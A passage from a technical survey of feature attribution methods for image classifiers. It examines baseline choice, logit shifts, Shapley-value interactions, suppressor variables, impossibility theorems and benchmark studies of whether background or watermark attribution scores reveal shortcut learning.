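A first-layer unit in the second network computes w·(x + m) + b₂, which equals the w·x + b₁ computed in the first network. The later layers and the gradients are also the same in both. But an all-zero baseline is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so Integrated Gradients gave different maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input also gave different maps. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was black, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data.

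In the brightness example, suppose a second classifier receives each brightness minus 0.5 and adds 1 to its output to compensate. Its output matches the first classifier's for every photograph, but its zero baseline is mid-grey instead of black, so the signed background share changes from 18% to −300%. This can happen by accident because Captum uses a baseline of zeros if the user supplies none, and image classifiers often receive pixel values with the average colour subtracted.

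Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every input and again adjusted the constants. The black baseline failed too, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. Averaging over noisy copies did not remove the underlying methods' sensitivity to input shifts.

The argument that shifting the images changes the attribution map holds only if the baseline x′ stays fixed. If the baseline shifts too, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and the map stays the same. Gradient-SHAP's baselines shift with the images when they are training images that went through the same preprocessing, even if the shift is a checkerboard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers do not state their baseline or present the result as the only correct one.

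### Shifting the logits without changing the probabilities

Adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret described this effect in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), before Lerma and Lucas analysed it, and concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

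This raises the question of why logit gradients highlight objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier's logits also form an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If exp S(c) is proportional to the joint probability of the image and class c, then

∂S(c)/∂x_i = ∂ log p(x | c)/∂x_i

On this reading, the gradient shows how to make the image more typical of its class. Networks trained on small photographs gave better gradient maps when the training brought their implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, and worse maps when it pushed the two apart. The training that improved the maps also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in one of the main comparisons.

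If they are right, an attribution map for the class "cow" could highlight a pasture because pastures are typical of cow photographs, even if the pasture does not help the network tell cows from other animals. Their experiments do not measure how much this effect contributes to a background score.

Later work has extended the argument, but logits are still used. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that shifting the logits of all classes by the same amount can brighten or dim parts of a class activation map, such as one from Grad-CAM, without changing the probabilities.

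*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, explains logits to avoid the vanishing gradient of the softmax. The paper acknowledges that this misses parts of the model that suppress an answer. An auditor can compute the background share for one class's logit and for the difference between that logit and another class's. If the share is much higher for the single logit, much of the background's contribution is probably common to both classes.

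### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had encountered this in their daily work. The paper also compared explanations directly. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between six methods on four tasks was below 0.5.

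Some of this disagreement is expected because methods such as Grad-CAM and Gradient-SHAP compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that, before calling two methods contradictory, researchers check that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare their baselines and treatment of missing pixels, and measure the approximation error of each against a run with more samples. The last check matters because two runs of the same method can also disagree, as the results of Hwang and colleagues show.

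Agreement between methods does not prove that they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so developers can control how much their model's explanations differ. Methods can also agree because they share a bias. For example, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input both assign zero attribution to black pixels when black is encoded as zero.

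### Settings to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Some items, such as a test with randomised model weights, help readers judge a result. Others are needed to reproduce it. Together with the choices specific to regional scores, a study of background reliance has to state:

- the trained model, the preprocessing of its input, and the output explained, including whether it is a logit, a probability or a logit difference and whether it belongs to the true or the predicted class;
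- the attribution method, the software version and any settings that differ from the defaults;
- the baseline image or, for a baseline set, its source, its size, its mix of classes and how the images were selected;
- the number of draws or integration steps, and the random seeds;
- the standard deviation of any added noise and the pixel scale it refers to;
- how the colour channels were combined, whether the map was smoothed or clipped, and whether the score uses signed, positive or absolute values;
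- the source of the masks, whether they are boxes or outlines, and the chance level;
- the test images, the averaging rule and the number of separately trained networks.

With the random seeds, another team can reproduce the exact score, but only repeated runs show how much the score depends on the random draws. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread over several runs. For Gradient-SHAP, this means repeating the calculation with new baselines from the same source and new positions along the paths.

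## Why a share of attribution is not the effect of removing the background

Even with all these settings fixed and the attributions computed exactly, the background's share of attribution can differ from the change in output caused by removing the background. They differ whenever the background's effect depends on how much of the object is present. A few small functions show how large the difference can be.

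### Equal shares, unequal effects

Let o stand for the object and b for the background. Each is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. The first classifier computes

f = o + b + 2ob

Its output is 4 for the photograph, 0 for the baseline and 1 if only one of the two regions is present. The last term is an interaction, which contributes only when both regions are present. A network might behave like this if pasture alone is weak evidence for "cow" but strong evidence when it appears next to something cow-shaped.

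Integrated Gradients fades both regions in together, so o and b both equal α at stage α. The gradient with respect to b is 1 + 2α, which averages 2 over the path. The background and the object therefore each receive an attribution of 2, and the background share is 50%. But removing the background lowers the output from 4 to 1, a loss of 75%. The background alone yields an output of 1, or 25% of the full output.

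The second classifier computes

f = o + b − ob

Here the output is 1 if the object, the background or both are present. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so the background share is again 50%. But removing the background leaves the output at 1.

The table adds two more functions for comparison. All the attributions are positive, so the signed, positive-only and absolute shares agree.

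| Function | Output for the photograph | Background share | Loss without the background | Output from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o + b | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| o + b + 2ob | 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| o + b − ob | 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| o + b − 1.5ob | 0.5 | 50% | −100% | 200% |

The share equals the loss only in the first row, where there is no interaction. In the last row, the loss is negative because removing the background raises the output from 0.5 to 1.

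No method that satisfies completeness could report these losses as its attributions, because completeness requires a total of 100%. By symmetry, removing the object causes the same loss as removing the background, so the losses for the two regions add up to 150% in the second row and 0% in the third. The third row also shows a weakness of removal as a measure. Removing either region alone causes no loss, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the classifier relies on neither.

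### The share as a Shapley value for two players

The 50% is simple to interpret if we treat the object and the background as two players in the sense of the Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution over all orders of joining. If the background joins first, it adds f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), its effect on an empty picture. If it joins second, it adds f(1, 1) − f(1, 0), the loss from removing it.

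For o + b + 2ob, the two contributions are 1 and 3, and their average is 2. For o + b − ob, they are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Integrated Gradients gave the same values. The 50% share is therefore the midpoint between 25% and 75% for the first function, and between 100% and 0% for the second.

The size of the interaction can be computed from four outputs:

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

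The Shapley value splits the interaction I equally between the two players, so the background's value is the loss from removing it minus I/2. For the first function, I = 2 and the background's value is 3 − 1 = 2. For the second, I = −1 and the value is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree here because both functions consist of sums and simple products. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods agree for all such functions in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, and *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) traces the result to a 2011 paper. For other interactions, the two methods can give different shares, as they did for the smaller of two inputs.

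Real attribution maps also have many more than two players. Suppose the output is the product of one object pixel and four background pixels, all 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Each pixel gets a fifth of the attribution, so the background share is 80%. If the whole background were a single player, its share would be 50%. The background gets more credit here only because it has more pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) points out that changing the units changes the players of the game, and therefore the explanation.

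### Contextual distractors

In the last row of the table, the background receives half of the attribution even though it cuts the output in half. This happens because the attribution averages the gradient over the whole fade from the baseline to the finished picture. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − 1.5α, which is positive for the first two thirds of the path and negative for the rest. Its average is 0.25, so the background's attribution is positive.

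*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies such regions in image classifiers and defines a contextual distractor as a region that lowers the logit of a given class when it is added to the otherwise complete image. The same region may still raise that logit when little of the object is visible. The Shapley value averages the region's effect over contexts of all sizes, from an empty image to a nearly complete one, so increases in the sparse contexts can outweigh the decrease in the full one.

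The least core, like the Shapley value, is a rule from game theory for dividing a classifier's output among regions. If the classifier's output for a group of regions alone is greater than the credit the group receives, the difference is the group's shortfall. The least core consists of the divisions of the full output that make the largest shortfall as small as possible.

For example, suppose the baseline gives a logit of 0, and a cow's head, its body and the grass each give 3 alone. The head and body together give 12, the grass with either part of the cow gives 6, and the whole picture gives 9. Adding the grass first or second raises the logit by 3, and adding it last lowers the logit by 3, so the grass has a Shapley value of (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = 1.

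In the least core, the grass gets 0 and the cow gets all 9. The cow's shortfall is then 12 − 9 = 3, and the grass's is 3 − 0 = 3. Moving credit in either direction would increase one of these shortfalls. In general, the least core gives a region at most the change it causes in the complete image plus the largest shortfall. Here that limit is −3 + 3 = 0. Removing the grass would raise the logit by 3, so the least core does not measure the removal effect either.

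### The red marker, the stove and the flagpole

To look for distractors in a controlled setting, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. They put a red marker on every dog image, 30% of the cat images and no bird images, so the marker mainly indicates a dog. They then divided each marked cat image into 64 patches and measured how the marker changed the cat logit with different random selections of the other patches visible.

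For each network, they kept 100 images in which the marker raised the cat logit, on average, in the weakest fifth of these contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. The average changes were +0.35 and −0.37 for the ResNet-50, and +0.92 and −1.33 for the transformer. They compared the credit per marker patch for the images in which the marker covered enough of a patch. For the ResNet-50, the Shapley value gave 0.220 and the least core gave 0.041. For the transformer, the figures were 0.419 and −0.221, so the two rules disagreed on whether the marker supported "cat".

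The result also depended on how the average weighted the contexts. In one test, the whole marker counted as a single player and every other patch was visible with the same probability. The marker's average effect on the ResNet-50 was 0.457 above its least-core credit when that probability was 20%, and 0.145 below it when the probability was 80%. The networks and images were the same in both cases.

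Nagarajan and colleagues found similar cases in Salient ImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with annotations of features that may be spurious. In a photograph of a stove, the distractor was the fire. Adding the fire to a context that already gave a stove logit of 9.00 lowered the logit by 1.19, yet the fire's credit was 3.60 under the Shapley value and 0.85 under the least core. In another photograph, adding a US flag to a strong context lowered the logit for "flagpole" by 2.82, yet the flag's credit was 3.76 under the Shapley value and 1.77 under the least core.

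They analysed 354 such regions for the ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer. For the ResNet-50, the Shapley value gave the region more credit than the least core did in 82.5% of cases, with an average of 2.34 compared with 1.26. For the transformer, it did so in 80.6% of cases, with an average of 2.18 compared with 1.65. For 200 random regions per network that affected the output without such a reversal, the least core gave more credit on average.

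Nagarajan and colleagues selected these cases for the sign reversal, so the figures do not show how common distractors are. A region qualified only if, on average, it helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, and if most sampled contexts in each group showed the expected sign. The selection also favoured high Shapley values. In the initial search, weak contexts made up 70% of a sample that weighted context sizes as the Shapley value does, so a region that helped in them was likely to have a positive Shapley value.

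None of these experiments used Gradient-SHAP. The calculation with 1 − 1.5α shows that Gradient-SHAP can make the same error, but not how often it does so on photographs.

### A background that cancels noise

A classifier can also use a background that contains no information about the label. Suppose it has to tell pale birds from dark ones. The label y is +1 for pale and −1 for dark, and the lighting adds an amount d to the brightness of the whole picture. The object then has the value o = y + d and the background has the value b = d. The lighting has nothing to do with the species, so the background alone predicts nothing. But the object alone is unreliable, because a dark bird in bright light can look pale. The classifier

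f = o − b = (y + d) − d = y

cancels the lighting and is always right.

Statisticians call a variable like b a suppressor. The example follows one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), in which one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both get equally large weights, although only the first contains the brain signal.

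For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients gives each input its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of 0 for both regions, a pale bird with d = 2 has attributions of 3 for the object and −2 for the background, so the absolute background share is 40%. With d = −0.5, both attributions are 0.5 and the share is 50%. The background doesn't predict the label by itself, but a classifier trained to ignore it would make more mistakes. These shares are therefore not evidence of a shortcut, though an auditor might read them that way.

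The uninformative input can even have the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, the first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, compared with 0.04 for the second. The best linear combination gives the second input twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Attributions also depend on how much each input varies, so with a baseline of zero, the root-mean-square attribution is about 1.8 for the first input and 0.8 for the second.

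*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many methods on a problem of this kind. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all give the suppressor non-zero attribution when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. So do tests that disturb an input and record the loss of accuracy. In the bird example, replacing only the background with the baseline changes the output for a dark bird with d = 2 from −1 to +1, the wrong label. Changing the lighting of the whole picture would not change the output.

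A method that uses only the model, the image and the baseline therefore cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. In another dataset, object and background might vary independently and each help to predict the label. The classifier o − b would then combine two cues instead of cancelling noise, but its map for an image with the same values would be identical. Wilming and colleagues found that some methods that use the training data assign zero to the suppressor. One uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is zero for the background in the bird example because the lighting is unrelated to the label.

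It is uncertain how much suppressors matter for photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, among other methods, did not reject suppressors, but says their effect in practice is hard to estimate. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest lighting, weather and things that partly cover the object as likely suppressors in images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, add a watermark that overlaps the object. A good classifier might use the watermark to work out what lies beneath it.

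### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far concern particular functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about what a user can infer from an attribution. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature of an image moves by up to δ and everything else stays fixed. For example, the user may want to distinguish a model whose output doesn't change from one whose output changes by at least a given amount.

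The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify, and the paper's definition of Integrated Gradients allows a whole distribution of baselines, which makes it the same as expected gradients.
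- The feature can take values further than δ from its current one, and at least some of the baselines have such values.
- The range of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the image and any number, there is a model that behaves that way and gives the feature that number as its attribution. For example, if a single feature b has the value 1 and a baseline of 0, its attribution is f(1) − f(0) by completeness, whatever the function f does in between. The function |2b − 1| gives an attribution of 0, although its output changes steeply around b = 1. The function min(2b, 1) gives an attribution of 1, although small changes around b = 1 have no effect on its output.

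Any rule for answering the user's question from the attribution alone therefore has a guaranteed detection rate no higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing at random. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so it also applies to a whole background.

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, completeness and linearity do not guarantee a correct answer, but the answer may be more accurate for trained networks. The theorem also concerns only changes that do not reach all of the baselines. If the baseline is a single image and the change replaces the background with that image, the second assumption fails. The functions at the start of the section show that the share can be wrong in that case too.

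To test whether real networks behave like the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images. They shifted single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions identified the features with a large effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient and the other local methods also failed on the image datasets. The image tests shifted single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about a background score, which sums the attributions of thousands of pixels.

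Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of cases in which the output depends on a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms. These runs cover every small change to the watermark. An auditor needs only one additional run to measure the effect of one particular replacement background on one image.

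### What attribution sets out to measure

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that the methods were never claimed to measure any of these other quantities. Sundararajan and Najmi define the task as distributing a model's prediction score for one input over its features, and include completeness in that definition. By this definition, 50% is correct for both o + b + 2ob and o + b − ob, because the two regions are interchangeable in each formula. The suppressor's attribution is also correct, since the classifier does subtract b. *Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that attribution methods aim to describe the model's function, but argues that this is not enough for finding faults in models or data.

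The defence holds for the mathematics, but less well for how people present the results. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves write that attributions for a loan decision "tell you how influential a feature was". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding admission criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Reading a background share as how much a classifier relies on the background also treats credit as an effect.

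If the classifier's output is the sum of one function of the object and another of the background, the background's attribution equals the loss in output from replacing the background with the baseline. An auditor can look for a violation of this condition by running the classifier on the photograph, the object alone, the background alone and the baseline, then computing I, the difference between the loss from removing the background and the effect of adding it to the baseline. If I is far from zero, the attribution cannot match both. A value near zero is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because the object and background can still interact partway along the fade from baseline to photograph, and cut-out objects and empty scenes may be unlike anything in the training data.

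## Tests of whether the score follows what the classifier learned

The small functions above show that a background share can mislead, but not how often it does for trained networks. To find out, experimenters can train networks that differ in a known way, such as whether the background predicts the label, and check whether the scores differ accordingly. Two such studies, one on traffic signs and one on watermarked pet photographs, appeared in 2025 and 2026. Older experiments tested weaker requirements, starting with whether a map changes at all when the network loses everything it has learned.

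### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computed a new attribution map at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with over 95% accuracy but which left them guessing on new images. If a method gives nearly the same map for one of these altered networks as for the original, the map can't show what the original network learned.

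The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients, the method in the study most closely related to Gradient-SHAP, had mixed results. Its map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after they randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed well above zero when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

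Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Randomizing the classifier's weights scrambles the gradient, including its sign, but the distance depends only on the image. Taking absolute values removes the scrambled signs, so much of the image is still visible in the attribution map.

This affects the absolute background share. Suppose an image has 20 object pixels with a brightness of 0.9 and 80 background pixels with a brightness of 0.2, and a random network has gradients of the same typical size everywhere. With a black baseline, the summed absolute attributions are proportional to 18 for the object and 16 for the background. The background share is 47%, far below the chance level of 80%, so an auditor might conclude that this untrained network concentrates on the object. With a white baseline, the sums are proportional to 2 and 64,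 and the background share is 97%.

Cedro and Chlebus found low correlations for Gradient-SHAP after randomising ten layers. This is reassuring about a share computed from absolute values only if their comparison also ignored signs.

The outcome of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on composite pictures, such as ones containing both a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever item determined the label and differed from those of a random network, so even Guided Backpropagation passed. When a picture has only one prominent object, a good map and an edge drawing may both highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence of whether the method works.

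Researchers still use weight randomisation as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of network, found little similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that drew random noise on every run would also pass. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the 2018 results that testing what a model relies on requires changing the image and observing the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists insensitivity to the model's weights among the open concerns about attribution methods.

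### Objects pasted into scenes

A stricter test uses networks that have learned different things from the same pictures. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made 100,000 pictures by pasting objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

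Yang and Kim first confirmed that the networks relied on different parts of the picture. The object network was 91.1% accurate on the composites and 93.1% accurate when grey replaced the scene, but only 9.7% accurate without the object. The scene network was 94.0% accurate on the composites, 95.5% without the object and 9.8% without the scene. Guessing would give 10%. A sound attribution method should therefore assign much more attribution to the object in the object network than in the scene network.

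They kept only positive attributions, scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the object's pixels. Among the methods that produce pixel maps, Grad-CAM showed a larger difference between the two networks than Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient or any other method. Averaging the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image increased its difference, but not to Grad-CAM's level.

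In a further experiment, they varied how strongly a scene network relied on a pasted dog. They pasted the dog into every training picture of some kinds of scene, ranging from one kind to all ten and always including bamboo forests. When the dog appeared in six kinds or fewer, removing it from bamboo forest pictures lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it appeared in seven or more, removing it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this loss closely, while the other pixel maps changed much less. Part of that difference may come from how the maps were scaled, since a map with a few extreme pixels has low values everywhere else. But Grad-CAM also had the highest correlation with the loss of accuracy, and correlation does not depend on scale.

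Yang and Kim's last test used dog-shaped patches that a program had adjusted until adding them barely changed any of the network's logits. For most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, over 80% of pictures still had much more attribution on the patch than on the pixels it covered. Integrated Gradients clearly highlighted the dog. The paper blames the multiplication by the input, as it does for the tests with random weights. Alternatively, some of the dog's pixels may have raised the logits while others lowered them by the same amount. The dog's signed attributions could then have a small sum, but a map of only the positive values would show the dog as important.

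Later experiments have also varied the strength of a cue step by step. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to the corner of a growing proportion of the dog pictures used for training, then added the same patch to pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, a larger fraction of the attribution fell on it. However, this method traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, so the result does not apply to Gradient-SHAP. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a similar design, with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of ten percentage points. In this design, a good method should give less attribution to genuine features, such as parts of a face, as the network's accuracy on pictures without the block declines.

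### Traffic signs in town and country

The study by Sielemann and colleagues comes closest to testing a background score as auditors would use it. They rendered six datasets of German traffic signs by computer, each with 82 kinds of sign and 500 training and 600 test images per kind. In three of the datasets, the background is correlated with the label. Each sign stands where the traffic code makes it most likely, so a sign warning of wildlife appears in the countryside and one warning of children appears in a town. In the other three, the program picks the surroundings at random. Both groups use the same 70 urban and 70 rural scenes. Within each group, the camera faces the sign squarely in one dataset, at moderately varying angles in another, and at strongly varying angles in the third.

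The researchers trained two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and an older ResNet-50 on each dataset. They then scored every network on the same 16,400 test images of signs seen from the front with correlated backgrounds. They made the attribution maps with Kernel SHAP, using a zero baseline and a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and with Grad-CAM, but did not include Gradient-SHAP.

The score, which the paper calls the pixel ratio, is the sign's share of the attribution. The paper describes two versions, which both divide the positive attribution on the sign by a total for the whole image. The first uses the total absolute attribution, and the second uses the total positive attribution. The second version equals one minus the positive-only background share. For the earlier ten-pixel example, the two versions give 36% and 50%. Additional negative attribution anywhere in the image,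 including on the sign, lowers the first version of the ratio.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the sign's share was after training on random backgrounds than after training on correlated ones. An auditor would expect a positive number.

| Network | Kernel SHAP: frontal / moderate / strong camera variation | Grad-CAM: frontal / moderate / strong camera variation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 2.6 / 2.1 / 0.5 | −4.1 / 3.9 / 5.0 |
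| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.7 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 12.8 / 11.5 / 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 / 0.6 / −0.3 | 1.4 / −0.6 / 0.4 |

With Kernel SHAP, eight of the nine differences have the expected sign, and those eight range from 0.0049 to 0.0257 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM gives larger differences for the ConvNeXts, but only seven of its nine have the expected sign. The two methods give differences of opposite sign in three of the nine comparisons. In one of these, ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, correlated training appears to increase background reliance when measured with Kernel SHAP but reduce it when measured with Grad-CAM.

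Sielemann and colleagues call the trend significant because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP. These intervals reflect only the variation between images, because the scores come from one trained network per combination. The agreement across networks is better evidence. If the direction of each comparison were random, at least eight of nine would come out as expected only 2% of the time, and at least seven of nine, as with Grad-CAM, 9% of the time.

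Even if the trend is real, the choice of network matters more. With frontal views, the sign's share under Kernel SHAP is 0.731 for the ResNet-50 trained on correlated backgrounds and 0.637 for the ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on random ones. An auditor comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the ConvNeXt-Tiny was the one trained on correlated backgrounds. The ranking of the two ConvNeXts also depends on the attribution method, since on all six datasets the smaller one has the lower share under Kernel SHAP and the higher share under Grad-CAM.

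### Why sign shapes changed the background score

The largest changes under Kernel SHAP came from training on signs of a single shape, not from correlated surroundings. Sielemann and colleagues trained separate networks on only circles, only triangles and only rectangles. The sign's share was 0.027 to 0.080 higher for these networks than for networks trained on all shapes and scored on the same images. Their explanation is that a network trained on many shapes can use the outline to rule out most classes, and it has to compare the sign with its surroundings to find the outline. Attribution just outside the edge would then reflect a sensible strategy.

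The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because training on one shape also reduced the classes from 82 to 25 and the training images from 41,000 to 12,500. A network with fewer classes to separate may need fewer cues of any kind. Training on 25 classes of mixed shapes would show how much of the change comes from the shapes.

Comparisons between shapes are even harder to interpret. Rectangular signs had the highest shares, followed by circular and then triangular ones. A triangle fills half of the rectangle around it and a circle fills 79%, so if the signs were about equally tall and wide, chance alone would produce the same order.

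The outline also complicates newer benchmarks. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they count any attribution to the background as an error. But a background with no information about the label can still help the network recognise the object. A network can hardly recognise a triangle without comparing pixels on both sides of its edge, and it may need the pixels inside the outline to tell whether the shape is filled.

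### What the correlated backgrounds did to accuracy

When the test images were also correlated, correlated training gave the higher mean accuracy, or the same after rounding, in all 18 of Sielemann and colleagues' comparisons. These covered three networks, three levels of camera variation and two ways of choosing the final weights. In a permutation test, the probability of such a result by chance was 0.0001. A higher background score therefore went with slightly better performance on data like the training data, contrary to the idea that a healthy classifier ignores the background.

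The gains were at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of the 49,200 images in a test set. On random backgrounds, the networks with correlated training lost at most 0.08 points. All accuracies were above 99%, because the signs are easy to recognise and a town or country scene can only narrow down the 82 classes a little. The study therefore tests whether a score can detect a weak influence, but it does not show how the score would respond if most decisions depended on the background.

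The accuracy results also do not confirm one of the paper's interpretations. The ResNet-50 had the smallest differences under Kernel SHAP, and Sielemann and colleagues take this as a sign that it could not get many useful clues from the background. But correlated training raised its accuracy on correlated tests by 0.02 to 0.04 points, at least as much as it typically did for the ConvNeXts.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

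Clark and colleagues used a much stronger cue and included Gradient-SHAP. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, reduced them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a watermark, which is a pale, translucent logo with lettering, covers part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, the watermark appears on half the pictures in each class, so it carries no information about the label. The third has no watermarks. For each version, they trained a small convolutional network 25 times, using five data splits and five random starts.

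The table gives the mean AUC on the three kinds of test data.

| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row learned the shortcut. Their AUC drops by 0.133 when the watermark stops predicting the label, while the AUC of the networks in the middle row hardly changes. A useful attribution score should separate these two groups.

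To compute the score, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each of 1,440 test photographs, one with the watermark and one without. They took the absolute value of every attribution, averaged each pixel's three colour channels, and divided the average over the watermark's 1,983 pixels by the average over the whole image. This ratio, called relative importance, has the same form as foreground focus, so its chance level is 1. They used Captum's default settings and an all-zero baseline. They also computed the score for two maps that don't involve a network, the output of an edge filter and the pixel values.

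| Map | Marked cats | Marked dogs | Unmarked cats | Unmarked dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-SHAP, watermark informative in training | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Gradient-SHAP, watermark uninformative in training | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Gradient-SHAP, watermark absent in training | 2.38 | 2.26 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

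The score is about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without, regardless of what the network learned about it. The watermark covers 12% of the image. For cats, that area's share of the absolute attribution rises from 13% without the watermark to 23% with it in networks that learned the shortcut, and from 12% to 21% in networks for which the watermark was uninformative. Networks trained without watermarks have the highest scores.

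In a statistical model of the Gradient-SHAP scores from all three groups of networks, whether the test image had a watermark explains 63% of the variance and the type of training explains 10%. With only the networks with informative and uninformative watermarks in the model, these figures are 68% and 2%. Integrated Gradients, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation gave similar results, and the type of training explained at most 3% of the variance between these two groups.

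Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how much a feature stands out through its brightness or sharp edges. Their edge filter supports this because it uses no network yet produces nearly the same scores as Gradient-SHAP. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark, similarly found that popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors.

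Under all five methods, networks that had learned the shortcut gave the watermark slightly more attribution than networks trained with uninformative watermarks. But the difference of about 0.17 is small compared with the 0.6 to 0.8 that the watermark adds in these networks. An auditor with a single network and a score of 1.8 could not tell whether it had learned the shortcut.

### Whether the networks responded to the uninformative watermark

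The experiment shows that the score does not indicate whether a watermark is informative. The maps may still be accurate descriptions of the networks, because a network can respond to a feature that has no relation to the label. The watermark may, for example, act as a suppressor.

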